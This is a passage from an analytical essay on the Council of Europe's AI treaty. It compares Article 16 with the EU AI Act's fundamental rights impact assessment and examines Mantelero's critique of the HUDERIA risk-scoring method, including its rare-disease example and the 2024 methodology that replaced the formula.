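Stoyanova compared the published drafts and found that protection weakened during the negotiations. The first draft, made public in June 2022, applied directly to public and private bodies. It gave people affected by AI specific rights, including access to relevant records and human review of decisions. It also required public authorities to have a legal basis for using AI and to consider beforehand whether the use was necessary and proportionate.

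The July 2023 draft removed most of this, including the direct regulation of companies, the specific rights, and what remained of the special requirements for public authorities. It also replaced national supervisory authorities with "oversight mechanisms". CAHAI had recommended several of the lost provisions, including direct rights for individuals, so the final treaty is weaker than both the committee's plan and the first draft.

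Stoyanova mentions the view that the participation of countries such as the United States weakened the safeguards. The governments' positions are confidential, so it is hard to show which country caused which change.

The first draft also had different levels of risk, which the negotiators removed early on. Stoyanova argues that the treaty's duties need not be weaker as a result. Her argument rests on how risk categories work in the AI Act. The Act lists systems used to examine asylum claims as high-risk, for instance, but excludes any that pose no significant risk of harm. It presumes there is no such risk when a system performs certain tasks, such as a "narrow procedural task" or preparatory work for a human assessment. The meaning of these exceptions is uncertain, and a system that falls within one avoids most of the high-risk rules. The treaty's general duties do not depend on such a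 classification.

This supports Mantelero's earlier warning that companies would try to stay outside the EU's list, but it is only a partial defence of the treaty. The treaty's rules on remedies and procedural safeguards apply only where AI "significantly" affects human rights, which raises the same problem, as Stoyanova acknowledges. States may also limit assessments to predefined categories, so they can reintroduce through national law the exclusions she criticises in the AI Act.

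### Article 16 and the EU's assessment

In 2022 Mantelero criticised the Commission for leaving organisations that use AI almost entirely out of risk management. The European Parliament later secured Article 27 of the AI Act, which requires some of them to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Baldinelli, in *Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration*, compares this duty with Article 16 of the treaty. She treats both as ways to make public authorities respect transparency, non-discrimination and accountability when they use AI, and considers the possible global effects of their different levels of protection.

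The table sets out the main differences, using the Council's Explanatory Report and Mantelero's 2024 analysis.

| | Article 16 of the treaty | Article 27 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Each state that is a party, and the EU | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations using AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance |
| Which AI systems | Potentially any system within the treaty's scope, but states may narrow the assessments | High-risk systems, except those for critical infrastructure |
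| What the assessment covers | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Fundamental rights |
| When | Throughout the system's life | Before use, with updates when relevant facts change |
| Role of affected people | States consider their views where appropriate | No duty to involve them |
| Reporting | Documentation, with public reporting where appropriate | The organisation notifies a market surveillance authority |

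Article 16 is broader, but Article 27 is easier to enforce because it assigns a specific task to a specific organisation. Mantelero was still dissatisfied with Article 27. Parliament had wanted the assessment for nearly all high-risk systems and proposed that organisations involve representatives of the people affected. The other EU institutions pressed for a narrower scope, and the final text dropped the duty to involve representatives. The Act also lets each member state set the penalties for ignoring Article 27, which Mantelero feared could leave rights without effective protection.

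If a private company uses AI to screen job applicants, Article 27 would not normally require it to assess the effect on their rights, although the system's provider would have duties under Article 9. Under the treaty, a government could require the company to carry out an assessment, or could choose another way to address the risk.

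## Why does he object to the proposed method for scoring harm to rights?

Mantelero thinks that the scoring method the Alan Turing Institute proposed to CAHAI in September 2021 assigns numbers to harm to rights without justifying the numbers, and that some of them measure the wrong thing. He examined the proposal in his 2024 article on the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment. The institute is the United Kingdom's national body for data science and AI. A method for setting the level of risk had therefore already been proposed when Mantelero complained in 2022 that the Council had not specified one.

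### What the Alan Turing Institute proposed

CAHAI's Policy Development Group had outlined a four-step assessment: identify the rights at stake, assess the impact on them, check the safeguards, and keep monitoring. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) turned this outline into procedures and forms for teams that build or use AI.

A team would begin with a preliminary risk analysis, a long questionnaire about the system and its setting. It would also consult the people the system might affect, then carry out a detailed impact assessment with them. Finally, it would write an "assurance case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it had met its goals. In the proposal, HUDERIA is the name of only the detailed impact assessment, but Mantelero uses it for the whole model.

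The score he criticises is part of the preliminary analysis. Leslie and colleagues meant it for deciding how much consultation and risk management a project needs, not whether the project is acceptable. In the detailed assessment, the team would reassess the gravity of the harm with the people affected and consider whether it is reversible. Probability would then play a secondary role or none.

### How the score works

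The questionnaire includes forty prompts about possible harms, such as discrimination or exposure to humiliation. Each harm that might apply gets points for how serious it would be in the worst case, how many people it would affect, and how likely it is.

| Level | Gravity | People affected | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Moderate or minor: 1 | 1–10,000: 0.5 | Unlikely: 1 |
| Second | Serious: 2 | 10,001–100,000: 1 | Possible: 2 |
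| Third | Critical: 3 | 100,001–1,000,000: 1.5 | Likely: 3 |
| Highest | Catastrophic: 4 | Over 1,000,000: 2 | Very likely: 4 |

Severity is the sum of the points for gravity and the points for people, with a maximum of 6. The "risk index number" is severity plus likelihood, with a maximum of 10. In a sample report, Leslie and colleagues give discrimination 3 points for gravity, 1 for people and 2 for likelihood. The total of 6 counts as moderate, while 5 is low and 7 is high.

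Risk analysts more often multiply severity by likelihood. Leslie and colleagues add them because they regard the levels as roughly logarithmic, with each level standing for a multiple of the one below. Adding the levels then has much the same effect as multiplying the underlying quantities. For example, the upper limit of each band for the number of people affected is ten times the last. Making the affected population a hundred times larger adds one point, the same as one step up in gravity or likelihood.

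### His objections to the scope and the scoring

To measure damage to democracy, an assessor needs a benchmark for how democratic a society is. Mantelero thinks this benchmark is hard to define, and that a single AI system's effect on democracy is hard to quantify. In 2022 he argued that assessors could examine particular parts of democratic life, such as participation or access to varied information, but that these are already matters of civil and political rights. The Policy Development Group had moved partly towards this view by suggesting that assessors use certain rights as proxies for democracy and the rule of law. But the gravity scale lists "catastrophic harm to democratic society" alongside loss of life and has no test for recognising it.

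He next objects to the weight given to severity, which can contribute up to 6 points, while likelihood can contribute only 4. An unlikely catastrophe affecting more than a million people scores 7, whereas a minor harm that is very likely to affect a few thousand scores 5.5. Leslie and colleagues defend this weighting by citing guidance from the UN human rights office, which treats severity as the "predominant factor" in human rights risk. They also argue, as a matter of precaution, that when there are reasonable grounds for concern but the facts are uncertain, the assessment should lean towards protecting people from the worst outcome.

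These are good reasons to give severity more weight but, as Mantelero argues, they don't justify a ratio of 6 to 4 in particular. A ratio of 5 to 4 or 8 to 4 would fit the UN guidance equally well, and would change which projects receive closer attention.

The gravity scale also takes into account how long a harm lasts. For example, a "critical" harm is enduring and a "serious" one is temporary. Mantelero objects that a serious harm can be irreversible. A university admissions system that wrongly rejects an applicant does less damage than a wrongful imprisonment, but the applicant may never recover the lost place. The scale has no level for a harm that is serious but irreversible.

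His objection to including duration in gravity at all is weaker. In a footnote on his own method, he says that the gravity of a rights violation usually depends on its intensity, consequences and duration. The proposed method's fault is that it rigidly pairs each level of gravity with a fixed length of time, though the pairing is looser at the top of the scale than he suggests, because the "catastrophic" level includes loss of liberty, which may be brief.

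Finally, the proposal uses a fixed matrix, a grid that assigns a level of risk to each combination of severity and likelihood. Mantelero doubts that one grid can suit every use of AI. He found that this one had a small area for medium risk between large areas for low and high risk, with no reason given, and that it left out some possible scores, such as a severity of 2. He makes a similar complaint about Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire for automated government decisions. The assessment cuts a project's risk score by 15% if the project earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards, and he found no evidence behind either figure.

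### The rare-disease example

Mantelero's clearest objection is to the bands for the number of people affected. He imagines an AI system in a national health service that discriminates against patients with a rare disease. Only 5,000 people have the disease, and the system may fail all of them. Because that is fewer than 10,000 people, the harm falls in the lowest band and adds just 0.5 points. A system that harmed 20,000 people out of ten million would add a full point.

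A project in the lowest band for number of people affected does not necessarily have the lowest level of risk. Suppose the harm is critical (3 points) and possible (2 points). With 5,000 patients the total is 5.5, between the scores that the sample report labels low and moderate. With more than a million patients it is 7, which is high. But if the harm to the 5,000 is very likely, their total rises to 7.5, above the score for the million. The bands therefore matter most in the middle of the scale, where a small number of people could keep a project from getting the closer scrutiny it needs.

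Mantelero does not discuss another complication, which is that Leslie and colleagues take the number of people from an earlier question about how many the *system* would affect, directly or indirectly, if the project grew as well as it could. A national health service treats millions, so a literal reading would put his example in the highest band. This corrects the score in his case, but the same number then applies to every harm. In the sample report, every harm listed gets 1 point for people. The number therefore cannot show when one small group bears all of the discrimination.

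### The same case by his method

Mantelero would replace the points with words. He rates each variable as low, medium, high or very high, and combines the variables in pairs using matrices with four levels on each side:

- probability and exposure give the likelihood;
- gravity and the effort needed to reverse the harm give the severity;
- likelihood and severity give the level of risk for one right.

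Exposure is the share of potentially at-risk people whom the harm could reach. Leslie and colleagues based their descriptions of likelihood partly on a 2021 table by Mantelero and Esposito, but they left out exposure and instead treated the number of people as part of severity.

Suppose the health system often fails to refer patients with the rare disease to a specialist, and late treatment causes permanent damage. For the right to health, probability is high, and exposure is very high because the fault could affect all 5,000 of them. Gravity is high, and the effort needed to reverse the harm is very high. Any sensible matrix would rate likelihood, severity and the final risk as high or above. If doctors could correct the mistake within days, without lasting damage, gravity and effort would fall, and so might the risk, although exposure would stay the same.

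The assessor would repeat the exercise for non-discrimination, privacy and any other right at stake, without offsetting one result against another. The health service would then choose safeguards, such as having a specialist review every patient the system declines to refer, and rate the risk again. Mantelero counts only measures that make the harm less likely, because he argues that merely softening the consequences would mean accepting some damage to the right.

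His use of proportions solves the rare-disease problem but can understate harm to large numbers of people. If a benefits system wrongly cuts off 500,000 of ten million claimants, exposure is low because only 5% are affected, even though the system harms a hundred times as many people as the health system. The result also depends on which group the assessor chooses. Mantelero says that only people potentially at risk should count, which for facial recognition trained mainly on white faces means people who are not white. If the health service compared the 5,000 with all its patients instead, their share would be tiny. An assessment should therefore report both the number of people harmed and their share of the relevant group.

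### Are his matrices any less arbitrary?

Mantelero avoids numbers because nobody can measure discrimination as a sensor measures temperature. This removes the false precision of a score like 5.5, but someone still has to weigh factors against each other, for example to decide whether a very grave harm that is easy to reverse counts as medium or high. His matrices show the result as the colour of a cell, while the Turing Institute's formula uses points.

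He gives two reasons for using four levels. An even number leaves assessors no middle option to settle on, and a four-level scale puts more emphasis on high risks without dividing low ones too finely. The second reason reflects a policy preference, since he wants the scale to match the focus on high risk in current AI regulation, much as Leslie and colleagues give severity more weight because UN guidance does.

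Mantelero accepts that no single matrix fits every case. He wants experts to adapt the matrix to the system they are assessing and record their choices so that others can challenge them. This is better than an unexplained formula, but it makes results harder to compare, and a company assessing its own product could choose a lenient design. He cites positive feedback from expert meetings in Istanbul, Barcelona and Ankara between 2022 and 2024 as evidence that the method works. A better test would be to give several teams the same case and see whether they reach the same level of risk.

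His method does have two clear advantages over the 2021 score. It keeps each right separate, whereas the proposal groups some rights under broad principles, and it can rate a harm as both moderate and irreversible.

### What the Council adopted in 2024

Mantelero's criticism predates the version that CAI adopted on 28 November 2024, which omits much of what he criticized. The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) keeps the preliminary analysis, now called the Context-Based Risk Analysis (COBRA), consultation, and the detailed assessment, but replaces the fourth element, the assurance case, with a mitigation plan.

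The official text no longer includes the points, the bands for people or the fixed matrix. Assessors instead consider scale (how serious the harm is), scope, reversibility and probability. His objections to the weight given to severity and to the fixed matrix therefore no longer apply.

The rare-disease objection is also much weaker now. Scope includes the number of people affected, but the Council of Europe also tells assessors to consider exposure, which it defines as the proportion of a group that the system harms. The 5,000 patients would have the highest possible exposure. Assessors look at both figures, so they would also notice the 500,000 benefit claimants.

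Scale and reversibility are now separate, so a harm can be both moderate and permanent. Duration has moved from gravity to scope, where it fits rather awkwardly with the number of people affected, but no fixed pairing remains. Assessors judge reversibility by the effort needed to overcome the harm, which is very close to Mantelero's variable. The similarity does not show that he caused the change, because Leslie and colleagues had already planned to consider reversibility at the later stage, an idea they took from UN guidance.

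His objection about democracy still fully applies, because the Council of Europe suggests paying particular attention to widespread and long-lasting effects on institutions and society but gives no benchmark for measuring them.

Dropping the formula also makes his 2022 complaint about how to set the level of risk relevant again. The methodology says only that "consideration may be given" to a way of combining the variables, and it lets the authorities or the project team choose between numbers, matrices and purely verbal judgements. A hospital could even use the 2021 formula, despite the faults Mantelero found in it.

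He too wanted experts to have some freedom, so he could hardly object to flexibility itself. But he would let them decide only the details of each matrix. He would fix the variables, the order in which assessors combine them, and the use of levels expressed in words.

Like the treaty's Explanatory Report, the adopted text lets assessors consider benefits early. During the preliminary analysis, a team initially decides whether the system's benefits, including wider social ones, outweigh its risks. Mantelero would have assessors weigh benefits against risks only after they have assessed each right. Otherwise, an attractive project may gain approval in principle before anyone has examined the harm in detail.

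### The tools issued since then

The Council planned to add a HUDERIA Model, a set of practical tools, to the methodology. At its last meeting, in November 2025, CAI adopted the first part, which supports the preliminary analysis. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) contains these tools: three lists of risk factors, covering a system's application, design and deployment, and two illustrative lists of areas of concern and sectors. They should help teams notice more possible harms. But the accompanying text still lets teams choose how to combine the four variables, so the tools do not resolve his 2022 complaint.

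The same publication says that the Committee of Ministers "approved" the model on 25 February 2026. In the decision itself, the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026), the ministers' deputies "took note" of the tools, which is a weaker endorsement. The tools are not binding under either wording.

A new committee on digital technologies, CDNET, took over the work in 2026. According to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026), the committee discussed further parts of the model in April, covering consultation, the division of responsibilities, public procurement and compatibility with other frameworks. It postponed work on templates for documenting an assessment. The parts on consultation and responsibilities are due by the end of 2026.

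Some organisations have begun to try the methodology. About 90 people from ministries, parliaments, data protection authorities and other bodies attended a training course in Strasbourg in June 2025, and Ukraine ran a pilot with start-ups. The Council of Europe reported positive initial feedback from the course. Mantelero offers the same kind of evidence for his matrices. Such feedback shows that people find the method useful, but not that separate teams would give the same harm the same rating.
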